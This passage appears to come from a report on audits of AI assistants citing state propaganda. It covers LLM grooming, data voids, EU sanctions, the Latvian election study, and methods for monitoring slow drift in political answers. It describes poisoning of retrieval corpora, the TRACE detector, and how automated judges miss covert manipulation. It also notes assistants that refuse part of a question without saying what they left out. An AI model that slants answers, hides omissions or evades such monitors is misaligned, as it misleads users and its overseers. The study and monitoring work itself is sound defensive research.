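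How often answers included Russian sources depended more on the wording of the question than on its language. These sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions with a pro-Russian assumption, and 24% of answers to requests for evidence to support a pro-Russian view. Across the five languages, the count varied only from about 9 to 12 out of 60 answers. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

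State material also reached answers through other sites. When asked in German, Italian and Spanish for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an English-language RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished. The link appeared beside verified sources, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the text came from RT.

The highest citation figure comes from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American national security think tank. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in October and November 2025. About a third of the questions were neutral, and the rest favoured one side or the other. Every prompt ended by asking the assistant to cite its sources, and 57% of the answers cited at least one outlet that FDD considers state-aligned.

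FDD's list is much broader than ISD's. It includes Turkish, Saudi and Egyptian media, as well as Al Jazeera, which assistants cited in response to 52% of the questions. FDD includes Al Jazeera because the Qatari government provides most of its funding, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar restricts the press. Counting it as independent would lower FDD's total, but FDD doesn't give a total without it.

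The study's results for Ukraine are more informative about Russian influence. Answers to 20% of the neutral questions on that war cited Pravda or TASS, the Russian state news agency. When asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, although no Pravda page appeared in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question. Most of the audits show, however, that an answer can cite a source without adopting its view. ChatGPT told FDD's researchers that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza, while linking to an Al Jazeera article whose headline gave a figure of 70% for no-go zones.

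### What EU sanctions require

Many of the Russian outlets in the ISD study are under EU sanctions, and the researchers connected through servers in EU countries to see what users there would get. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the EU has banned the broadcast and distribution of content from several Russian state-controlled outlets since March 2022. The ban is based on Regulations 2022/350 and 2022/879, and the EU's General Court has upheld it.

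The EU introduced the ban before ChatGPT existed. Companies that carry a television channel or host its videos clearly distribute its content, but it is less clear whether an assistant does so when it links to an RT article, quotes a sentence from it or paraphrases its argument. Maristany de las Casas asked the European Commission to explain how the sanctions apply to chatbots and what companies must do to comply.

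The ban covers only named outlets, so it does not stop an assistant from citing the website of Russia's foreign ministry. A ban on distribution also does not obviously require a company to label state sources, correct their claims or remove their articles from training data. TildeOpen's developers chose to filter out such articles, and cited the sanctions as one of their reasons.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, places extra duties on the largest online platforms and search engines, including assessing the risks their services create. A service can come under these rules once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million in the six months to September 2025. The act would let regulators ask how a company handles state propaganda in general, without first deciding whether each link breaks the sanctions.

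### The Latvian election

The largest of these audits comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which NATO accredits but does not command. In September 2026, shortly before Latvia's parliamentary election, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, announced its first public findings, saying that someone had most likely tried to poison language models in connection with the vote.

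According to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026), the centre put more than 50 questions to several models. Russian propaganda had little influence on answers in Latvian, but it affected about 40% of answers in Russian. Claude relied on official Kremlin sources in about 30% of the cases tested. The centre found nothing similar in another country. Jauns.lv's *Sārts brīdina* quotes Sārts as concluding from this comparison that Latvia faced some kind of targeted system.

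On 17 November, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) published the centre's full results in *LLM grooming, measured* and reached a different conclusion. They analysed 18,263 answers about the election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source owned or influenced by a state the researchers classed as hostile, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

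The Polish defence news site Defence24 reports in *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* that only 44 of the 4,531 hostile citations, about 1%, led to the Pravda network. Assistants far more often cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik, the Russian online encyclopaedia Ruwiki and Russian-language websites that had existed for years. Most of these publishers work under their own names.

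The sources appeared most often in answers on widely covered subjects. According to Defence24, the rate was 54.3% for questions about history, language and national minorities, and 52.9% for questions about the parties' positions. The rate also varied with wording. When researchers asked about discrimination against Russian-speaking residents, 80% of answers cited a hostile source, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights.

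Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the answers were generally factual, so the 34.6% is not a rate of false answers. A link to the Russian foreign ministry can be the best evidence of what the Russian government thinks. But only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state outlets named such an outlet in the text.

The researchers give two reasons for doubting that a campaign against the election explains the pattern. The rate did not rise as the vote approached, and they found a similar difference between languages in Sweden, which also held an election in 2026. There, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile sources, compared with at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali. Comparing Russian answers about Latvia only with Swedish answers about Sweden would have made Latvia look like a special case.

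The comparison with Sweden is stronger evidence than the comparison over time. An operation timed for the election should have produced a rise, but a gradual campaign that began years earlier could have kept the rate level throughout the study. The Swedish results show that assistants rely on Russian state sources when answering in Russian, even about a country with a much smaller Russian-speaking audience. The Latvian rate was still almost 14 points higher. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute this to Latvia's Russian-language media environment, which reflects decades of Russian efforts to influence Russian speakers abroad. If they are right, a long influence effort did shape the answers, but most of it was aimed at people rather than AI assistants.

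### Why the figures differ

The table includes two audits from earlier sections, one by Miller and colleagues at Demos and one by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). The dates are publication dates.

| Audit | Questions and languages | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda, a third of them in prompts meant to produce misinformation; English | Answers repeating the claim, including some with a caution | 33.6% |
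| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Kremlin-linked claims, mostly narrow; English | Answers supporting the claim; answers citing Pravda | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | War in Ukraine, a third of them neutral; five western European languages | Answers citing a source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
| FDD, March 2026 | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, about a third of them neutral; English | Answers citing any outlet on a broad list of state-aligned media | 57% |
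| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation; English, French and German | Answers endorsing the claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| NPR, August 2026 | Recent false stories from three states, half in leading questions; English | Answers debunking the story | About 75% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Kremlin-aligned claims with little mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claim, even to reject it | 70% and 71% |
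| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Latvian election; Russian, English and Latvian | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6%, 9.8% and 4.0% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what each group counts, shown in the third column. If an assistant explains that a story is false and links to the Russian site that started it, GDI would count the answer as repeating the claim, ISD would count the citation, and NewsGuard would count a debunk. None of these methods is a mistake, but they measure different things, so averaging their results would be meaningless.

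Citations are also an imperfect measure of what influenced an answer. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Products that show few links also do better in a count of citations, regardless of which sources they used. Gemini had the fewest Russian sources in the ISD study, but it did not always provide links and it refused some of the loaded questions.

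The mix of questions affects the result as well. If a share w of the questions is of a certain type, and a share r of the answers to that type contains what the researchers are looking for, the overall rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃.

ISD asked equal numbers of neutral, biased and malicious questions, so its overall rate of about 18% is the simple average of the rates for the three types (11%, 18% and 24%). If 90% of the questions had been neutral, 5% biased and 5% malicious, the overall rate would have been 12%. That figure would still apply only to people asking about the war in Ukraine.

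Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, tried to remove researchers' own choices from the testing. Their software samples documented propaganda and news items, generates questions from them and checks whether the answers of five models reproduce Kremlin arguments, give the Kremlin's view without context or cite known propaganda outlets. Such answers were much rarer than earlier small studies would suggest, and rarest for questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

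How researchers reach a model can also change the result. Automated audits usually send questions through an application programming interface (API), the connection developers use, while most people use a chat page. When FDD repeated its questions through the API, Pravda appeared about a fifth as often as in the chat products, and Al Jazeera's share of answers on Gaza fell from 70% to 45%. FDD could not explain the difference, but it gives researchers a reason to check low figures from automated tests against what users see.

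Language makes little difference in some audits and a large difference in others. The five languages in the ISD study all have large independent media, and ISD did not test Russian. In a NewsGuard test of ten false claims that favoured China, chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and more often in Mandarin, where state-sponsored content heavily influences the websites they search. Waight and colleagues likewise found that models give answers more favourable to a government in the language whose media it controls.

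Product rankings have not been stable either. For Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists asked five free chatbots four questions containing Kremlin messages. Gemini's answers had the fewest propaganda sources and Grok's had the most. A year later, in the Russian-language answers that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected, Gemini had the highest rate of the four products, at 57.5%, followed by Claude at 41.4%, Google AI Overviews at 20% and OpenAI Search at 16.8%. The earlier test was tiny, and the companies had changed their products in the meantime, so neither ranking is a reliable guide for choosing an assistant today.

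Audits that use fresh stories are harder for assistants than those that use famous ones, because fact-checkers have had less time to respond. Most audits record only the first reply, but Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better reply.

### Grooming, data voids and ordinary source selection

John Mark Dougan, a former police officer who works for the Russian influence operation Storm-1516, predicted in a Moscow speech in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard quoted the speech and took the 33% rate in its audit as confirmation that this was happening, but an audit cannot establish a publisher's motive.

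Alyukov and colleagues compared two explanations, grooming and data voids. They argued that successful grooming would make Pravda sites appear in answers to many kinds of question, while data voids would make them appear mainly in answers about subjects with little reliable coverage. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's specific prompts and 20 to the team's own narrow ones, so none were responses to the prompts about the three widely debunked claims. The team concluded that data voids explained the pattern better.

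The links suggest that people who ask ordinary questions are unlikely to see Pravda pages. But the test cannot rule out grooming, because a successful campaign would also do best where it had the least competition. The team replied that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the same events. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without looking for them, so its lack of focus is weak evidence about its aims.

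The test also came too early to reveal much about training data, because Common Crawl had begun archiving the English Pravda site in bulk only five months before. Any Pravda material the chatbots cited almost certainly came from web search. Pravda links also do not explain most of the answers that supported false claims, since 17 of the 21 did not use one for support. Those chatbots may have used other sites, learned the claim in training or accepted a false premise in the prompt. The researchers thought the models were unlikely to have invented the claims, because several chatbots supported the same ones and none made up web addresses.

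The Latvian results fit neither explanation well. The main sources were official Russian institutions and established outlets, not a covert network, and they appeared most often on well-documented subjects, not in data voids. One would expect this if assistants simply searched in the user's language and chose pages that matched the question. A Russian-language search about minorities in Latvia will find many pages from Russian institutions, because they have written about the subject for decades.

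Gemini cited hostile sources almost three times as often as AI Overviews, although both are Google products and FDD reports that Gemini searches Google's own index. The same campaign pages would have been available to both, so the gap probably comes from how each product words its searches and selects from the results, steps that Google controls.

An assistant's ordinary selection of sources can favour state media in English too. Besides paywalls, FDD blames news sites that block AI crawlers. It cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages to answer questions. Reliable reporting exists in this case, but the assistant cannot read it. At an event about its research, FDD (2026) described the result as a "massive void" that state-aligned media fill.

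People can also create data voids on purpose, which weakens the contrast between voids and grooming. Because a void is a state of the available information and grooming is an activity, one can lead to the other. Alyukov and colleagues accept that voids may sometimes be artificial, and the Global Disinformation Index describes them as blind spots that adversaries "can create and exploit".

The simplest method is to invent an event, as with the story of the Danish pilot. In another example, NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots in its audit why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Zelensky had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Six chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and one of them cited three articles from a Pravda site devoted to Trump.

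An invented detail, such as an exact sum of stolen money, can create a void even in a well-covered subject like American aid to Ukraine. A user who has seen the rumour will probably include the sum in a question, and the search will favour pages that contain it. Governments can also create voids by suppressing other accounts, as Russian law does for the war in Ukraine.

Some researchers worry that too much attention to grooming will do harm. A commentary from UTS asked whether the public was "in the middle of a moral panic". Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can also reduce trust in reliable news. They also think this alarm distracts from hostile groups' more routine uses of AI, such as writing phishing messages. These concerns are good reasons to report the rates accurately, but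 they are not evidence that the rates are lower than measured.

The explanations call for different remedies. Blocking every Pravda site would have removed only 1% of the hostile citations in the Latvian study. Blocking all Russian state sources would have removed many more, but it would also have kept assistants from quoting the Russian government on its own policies. Publishing new articles helps when a subject has no reliable coverage, but that was not the main problem in Latvia. Assistants cited far fewer hostile sources when people asked in Latvian, so when someone asks about Latvia in Russian, developers could have the assistant search in Latvian and English as well as Russian.

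## How a slow shift in answers can be detected

A slow shift can be detected only if someone asks the same questions repeatedly and scores the answers the same way each time. Most auditors ask their questions only once. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring instead. Assistants change often, sometimes without notice, and if nobody asked an assistant a question last year, nobody can find out now how it would have answered.

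### A fixed panel of questions

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, during the American election campaign. They wrote 573 questions and combined each with 22 prompt variations, making 12,606 prompts. The answers to some questions should not have depended on the state of the race, while the answers to others could reasonably change with the news. When answers to the first kind changed, the likely cause was a change in the model or the software around it.

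A panel of questions on Crimea could likewise separate past events from current ones. An assistant's account of the events of 2014 should change little, whereas the right answer to who holds a village on the front line may change within days. The panel also needs control questions, for example about a border dispute that the suspected campaign has never mentioned. If answers about that dispute shift as much as those about Crimea, the campaign is an unlikely explanation.

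Each round of testing also has to use the same type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to two Swiss sets of political questions. The models sided more with the left on general principles but more with the centre-right on specific bills from referendums. A monitor who switched from one set to the other between rounds would record a political shift even if the model had not changed.

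As Cen and colleagues note, a monitor using a fixed panel of questions cannot follow up a suspicious answer with new ones, so it can miss a model's worst behaviour. The panel also has no questions about stories that a campaign invents after the first round. A monitor can add new questions each round but should report those results separately.

Each question needs a fixed translation in every language the monitor covers. Assistants in the Latvian election study cited hostile-state sources almost nine times as often in Russian as in Latvian, and an English panel would have missed most of that difference. It is therefore risky to assume that the language of the test doesn't matter, as studies of political drift usually do, according to *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026).

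Coders then mark the stance of each answer. They should see answers from all rounds mixed together, without dates or model names. Otherwise a coder who expects a drift may find one, and a coder who becomes stricter over the year will create one. Two people should mark the same sample so that the team can calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

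If two coders agree on 90% of answers and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.8.

The monitor must also save every answer in full, because companies retire old models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers from February with Grok 4.3's answers from July. The later version differed in which users it answered and in the content of its answers. xAI no longer offers Grok 3, so nobody can test it further.

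As an additional baseline, a monitor can download an open model and give it the same questions and a live web search in every round, without changing its weights. If the model's answers still shift by more than chance, the search results have probably changed.

Researchers need to record the date, language, product, model version and search setting for each answer, along with every source shown. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, by Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, recommends testing versions with dated identifiers, so that researchers know which model gave each answer. The APIs that developers use often provide these identifiers, but the chat pages that most people use may not.

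### Random variation between runs

The same question can produce different answers on the same day because an AI assistant picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and its web searches return different pages from one run to the next. Hamming loss measures this variation as the share of questions whose answers get different codes in two runs.

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in October 2023 in which four people typed the same 28 questions about the war in Ukraine into three chatbots. Accuracy ratings differed between two runs of Perplexity on only 3% of the questions, but between two runs of Bing Chat on 53%. One run of Google's Bard rejected the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, while another treated it as a realistic possibility. Anyone who had asked Bing Chat once in October and once in November could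 easily have mistaken random variation for a real shift in its answers. All three products have changed a great deal since then.

An average can be reliable even when the Hamming loss is high, because random differences can cancel out. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a language model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. The recommendation changed for 15% of respondents, a Hamming loss of 0.15, but each party's share of the recommendations stayed almost the same.

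Hamming loss measures the share of answers that differ between two runs, but not the direction of the change. Suppose two runs of 100 questions differ on ten answers, giving a Hamming loss of 0.10. If all ten move from neutral to supportive, the stance score rises by 0.10. If five move from neutral to supportive and five from neutral to opposed, the stance score doesn't change. A monitor therefore needs Hamming loss to measure noise and the stance score to measure drift.

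Running the panel twice on the same day shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) did this for 30 days in September and October 2026. Five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral rated 40 actions by American presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action.

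Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because the list of actions was shuffled each day. For every chatbot except Mistral's, the difference then grew by no more than 0.14 points over the next 24 days. Shuffling the list had about as much effect as waiting more than three weeks, so a monitor should keep the order fixed or ask each question in a new chat.

### Why month-to-month checks miss a slow drift

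The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures. A campaign moves an assistant's stance score by 0.02 a month, and a monitor wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed in each of two rounds is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where δ is the size of the shift and σ is the standard deviation of a single answer's mark. Let σ be 0.74, which is roughly what the confidence intervals in Yang and colleagues' experiment with one-sided documents imply. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, with one answer per question.

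| Months between the two rounds | Shift in stance score | Questions needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | about 21,500 |
| 2 | 0.04 | about 5,400 |
| 3 | 0.06 | about 2,400 |
| 6 | 0.12 | about 600 |
| 12 | 0.24 | about 150 |

After six months the shift is six times as large as after one, so detecting it takes only a thirty-sixth as many questions. A team that asks 600 questions a month and compares each month with the one before has less than an 8% chance of noticing the drift in any one comparison, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. The same team has an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing the sixth month with the original baseline. A developer who tests each new version only against the previous one can also miss a slow drift, because every version can pass while the total shift keeps growing.

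Asking 60 questions ten times gives 600 answers, but they contain less information about the subject than answers to 600 different questions. Using the same questions in every round does help, because the monitor can compare each question's marks between rounds. If the marks from two rounds had a correlation of 0.8, the numbers needed would fall by four-fifths, to about 4,300 for adjacent months and 120 for six months.

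Fitting a trend through all rounds of testing uses the data better than comparing two of them. *Changing Tunes* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right. The shifts often coincided with new model versions, so the companies' own decisions could have caused them.

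### Updates that look like drift

Political measurements can change a lot between model versions, in either direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored successive models on how consistently they handled politically opposed requests. OpenAI's average fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then recovered to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. xAI's average fell from 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 48.4% for Grok 4.3. With changes this large, someone monitoring for a campaign could easily miss its small effect or mistake an ordinary update for a campaign.

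Products can also change while the version name stays the same. Vasilyev found three such changes in one month:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data than usual. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated proposed reforms as less contested.
- Mistral moved the account to a new interface, and the visible signs were a renamed option and a missing one. The chatbot's ratings became milder, and its comments grew to three or four times their former length.
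- Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It returned to normal on release day, and no published change to its instructions explains the episode.

A log of version names is not enough to detect changes like these. Control questions can help, as can asking the model its training cutoff every day. The cutoff question revealed the change in Sonnet but not the one in Opus, which appeared only in Opus's judgements.

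Changes in refusals can also shift a score. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) introduced AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals using prompts based on more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages. Metaxa, who helped build the system, and Engler report that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, and that its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have reacted to events, but does not prove it.

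Some refusals are hard to count because the model gives a partial answer without mentioning what it left out. Hedging causes a similar problem because an assistant that moves from taking sides to hedging will get a stance score closer to 0 even if its sources are as slanted as before. The models in *Changing Tunes* hedged more over time.

### NewsGuard's comparison of August 2024 and August 2025

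NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared how ten chatbots handled false claims in the news at two points a year apart. The comparison shows how several causes can combine to shift chatbots' answers.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

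The share of false answers almost doubled, but debunks also became more common, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near-doubling across all questions. The chatbots may also have declined the hardest questions in 2024, so even this smaller increase could reflect harder questions rather than worse answers.

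NewsGuard blames the rise on web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent news but exposed them to unreliable pages. This explanation fits the fall in refusals, but it does not fit every product. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports the largest reversal for Perplexity, which debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. Something else must have changed, because Perplexity was already searching the web when Makhortykh and colleagues tested it in 2023, and it had no refusals in August 2024. Mistral's rate was 36.67% in both years.

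The claims had certainly changed, because NewsGuard picks new ones from each month's news. The audit used ten claims, each in the same three kinds of wording as NewsGuard's Pravda audit (Euronews, 2025). Each chatbot's percentage is therefore based on 30 answers, and one unusually convincing story can move the whole average. The 2025 audit also tested new products, including the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-5, which NewsGuard lists as ChatGPT-5.

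The measure is unstable from month to month. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found false information in 28% of answers from 11 chatbots. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the figure at 20%, and in August it was 35% for ten chatbots. Measured from August 2024, the rise was two percentage points by July 2025 and 17 by August 2025.

Later audits can't simply extend the series either. The 65% of answers that debunked a claim in August 2025 can't be compared directly with the roughly three-quarters that NPR found in 2026, because NPR used no malicious prompts and had a stricter definition of a debunk. NewsGuard's comparison is good evidence that chatbots had stopped declining news questions, but it can't show whether Russian or other campaigns had become more effective.

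### Tracing a shift to its source

A monitor who finds a shift can first repeat the questions with web search turned off. If the shift remains, it probably comes from the model or the company's instructions, and if it disappears, search is the more likely cause. Cen and colleagues included this comparison in their panel by testing models with and without search. The result isn't always clear, because a model may word its answers more cautiously when it has no sources.

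A monitor that saves the pages an assistant retrieves can test more precisely why its answers changed. Suppose an assistant's answer about Crimea scored 0 in March and +1 in September. The monitor can give the September model the pages that the assistant retrieved in March. If the score goes back to 0, the new pages probably caused the change. If it stays at +1, the model or its instructions probably did. The monitor should run the September model several times with each set of pages, because its answers can vary by chance.

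Unusual phrases can help show whether a campaign's story has entered training data. Sadeghi lists names that campaigns have used in false stories about President Zelensky's purchases, including that of a superyacht, My Legacy. If a model links the yacht to Zelensky with search off, it probably learned the connection in training. But fact-checks also contain the name, so the test cannot show that the model trained on the campaign's own pages.

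If a model can complete a longer passage, such as one of the 20-word phrases that Waight and colleagues took from Chinese state media, that is better evidence that it was trained on a particular source. However, a model may fail to complete a passage even if it was trained on the source.

A monitor should track stories as well as websites. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then cited the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. Someone counting only Pravda web addresses would have seen an improvement, even though Copilot was still citing the network.

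When search is responsible, attribution methods estimate which retrieved words influenced the answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a method called TRACE. For each token in a document, it calculates

influence = ‖∇ log P(y)‖,

where P(y) is the probability that the model begins its answer with a set phrase, such as "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient, ∇, measures how much that probability would change if the numbers representing the token changed slightly. If the same influential words recur in several documents, TRACE runs a second check and may then flag the set as poisoned.

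The team tested TRACE on planted texts from the *PoisonedRAG* experiment. When tuned for detection, it flagged over 90% of the poisoned sets for nearly every model. With more balanced settings, it flagged about 88% of the poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. The false alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test where at least three honest documents supported the same correct answer. This is because TRACE detects agreement that drives an answer, whether the agreement comes from a campaign or from the facts.

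TRACE is a poor test for framing because documents can favour one side using different arguments and share no telling phrase. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Automated judges and rare slant

Monitoring teams can rarely have people read every answer, so they often use a language model as a judge. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well such judges detect covert attempts to influence a user, which they call hidden intentions. They defined ten kinds, including political manipulation, deliberate vagueness and a false impression of consensus, and had two small models produce answers with and without these hidden intentions.

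Judges did fairly well when the researchers described the kind of manipulation to look for, but worse when they had to look for manipulation of any kind. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of the manipulative answers with a description and 52% without one. Without a description, the newer GPT-5.4 missed 27% and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean answers, while the older GPT-4.1 missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%.

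Half the answers in this test were manipulative. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If 100 out of 10,000 answers were slanted and GPT-5.4 made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would flag 73 slanted answers and 990 clean ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Real slant may also be harder to spot, since the manipulation in the test was overt and confined to a single reply.

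Such a judge can still help measure drift, though it is of little use for identifying individual slanted answers. If the slanted share rose from 1% to 5%, GPT-5.4 would flag about 13% of all answers instead of 10.6%. With enough answers, a monitor could detect that rise without knowing which flags were correct. This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, so the monitor should use the same judge throughout. It should also have people check a sample from every round, because a change in the assistant's writing style could affect how often the judge makes mistakes.

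### What developers test and what only they can see

OpenAI and Anthropic both published political-bias tests in late 2025. According to Metaxa and Engler, the companies' aims differ slightly. Anthropic seeks "political even-handedness", while OpenAI emphasizes objectivity and says that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Anthropic made its automated test open source, so outsiders can run it on successive models.

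Either test could reveal a drift if the company kept the questions and the grader fixed and published the results for every version. But a test of balance between left and right can miss slant towards a foreign government, because an account of Crimea that favours Russia may favour neither side of American politics. OpenAI's test would also miss a drift in search results, because it leaves out web search.

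Developers can investigate a shift far more thoroughly than outsiders. They can see:

- the training data and user ratings behind each version
- changes to the hidden instructions and safety filters
- the pages a search returned, including those the answer did not cite
- which model handled each conversation, and what it had stored about the user

Developers can also rerun a retired model alongside its replacement, on the same day and with the same documents. Anthropic could presumably find out what happened to Opus 5 in September 2026, whereas Vasilyev could only show that something had happened. But even a developer would struggle to link a slight change in framing to particular training documents. The most direct test would be to train another copy of the model without those documents, which is very expensive for a large model.

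### Following a campaign across model versions

The main monitoring studies, Cen et al. and *Changing Tunes*, measured how models' answers changed but did not connect those changes to what any outside group was publishing. NewsGuard follows claims made by campaigns but replaces those claims every month. DFRLab counted the Pravda pages entering Common Crawl, but the model it tested was older than most of those pages.

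Waight and colleagues come closest to following one body of propaganda across model versions, because they repeated some of their tests on newer models. But Chinese state media had been accumulating online long before chatbots existed, so there was no baseline from before the propaganda appeared.

The Pravda network would allow a better test, because its articles have dates. Researchers could select false stories that it began spreading in a known month and similar ones that it did not carry. They could ask successive models about both groups with search turned off. If the network's articles had influenced training, models whose data ended before that month should treat the two groups alike, and later models should repeat the network's stories more often than the others.

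## How slanted answers change what users think

Only the AI companies could count how many people receive slanted answers, and they have not published a count. But researchers have run experiments on how much a slanted answer changes a reader's opinion.

### How many people see these answers

In 2026, the group that coined the term LLM grooming tried to estimate exposure. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* concludes that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. For each country, the calculation multiplies four quantities:

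exposure = V × U × P × R

V is the number of visits people make to chatbots for news each month. It comes from a Reuters survey and assumes each user makes one visit a month. U is the share of those visits that concern Ukraine, which the group estimated from Google Trends. P is the average number of prompts per visit, taken from a study of chatbot use in general. R is the share of answers with Russian influence. The group set it at 18%, the share the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found in its audit.

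Because the four quantities are multiplied, an error in one changes the result by the same proportion.

| Change to one quantity | Answers per month |
|---|---|
| None | 504,000 |
| Four visits a month per user instead of one | 2.0 million |
| Half the share of visits concerning Ukraine | 252,000 |
| ISD's rate for neutral questions (11%) instead of its overall rate | 308,000 |

If all four were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 32,000 or as high as 8 million.

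The share for Ukraine is probably the weakest of the four. Google Trends shows how popular topics are relative to one another, not what share of all searches each one has. In the group's example, one topic scores 50 and another 100, so the first makes up a third of the total. If a third topic also scored 100, the first topic's share would fall to a fifth. Ukraine's share therefore depends on which other topics the group compared it with. The group also assumes that people ask chatbots about the same subjects they look up on Google.

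The American Sunlight Project calls its figure a conservative baseline, because many people visit more than once a month and some questions about the war don't mention Ukraine. But other choices push the figure up, so the words "at least" are not justified. Two-thirds of ISD's questions were biased or malicious, and the calculation applies the survey percentages to whole populations, including children.

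The group presents its figure of half a million answers a month as exposure to "groomed outputs", but ISD counted citations of Russian sources, not answers that a campaign had changed. Even if that figure is right, it amounts to about one answer a month for every 900 people in the EU.

### One-sided summaries of balanced sources

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to what a campaign might achieve through search. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary of the same results that covered only the benefits or only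 the harms.

The summary added no information to the page, but it moved people's attitudes towards the view it favoured by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and their support for policies by about a third of a point. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

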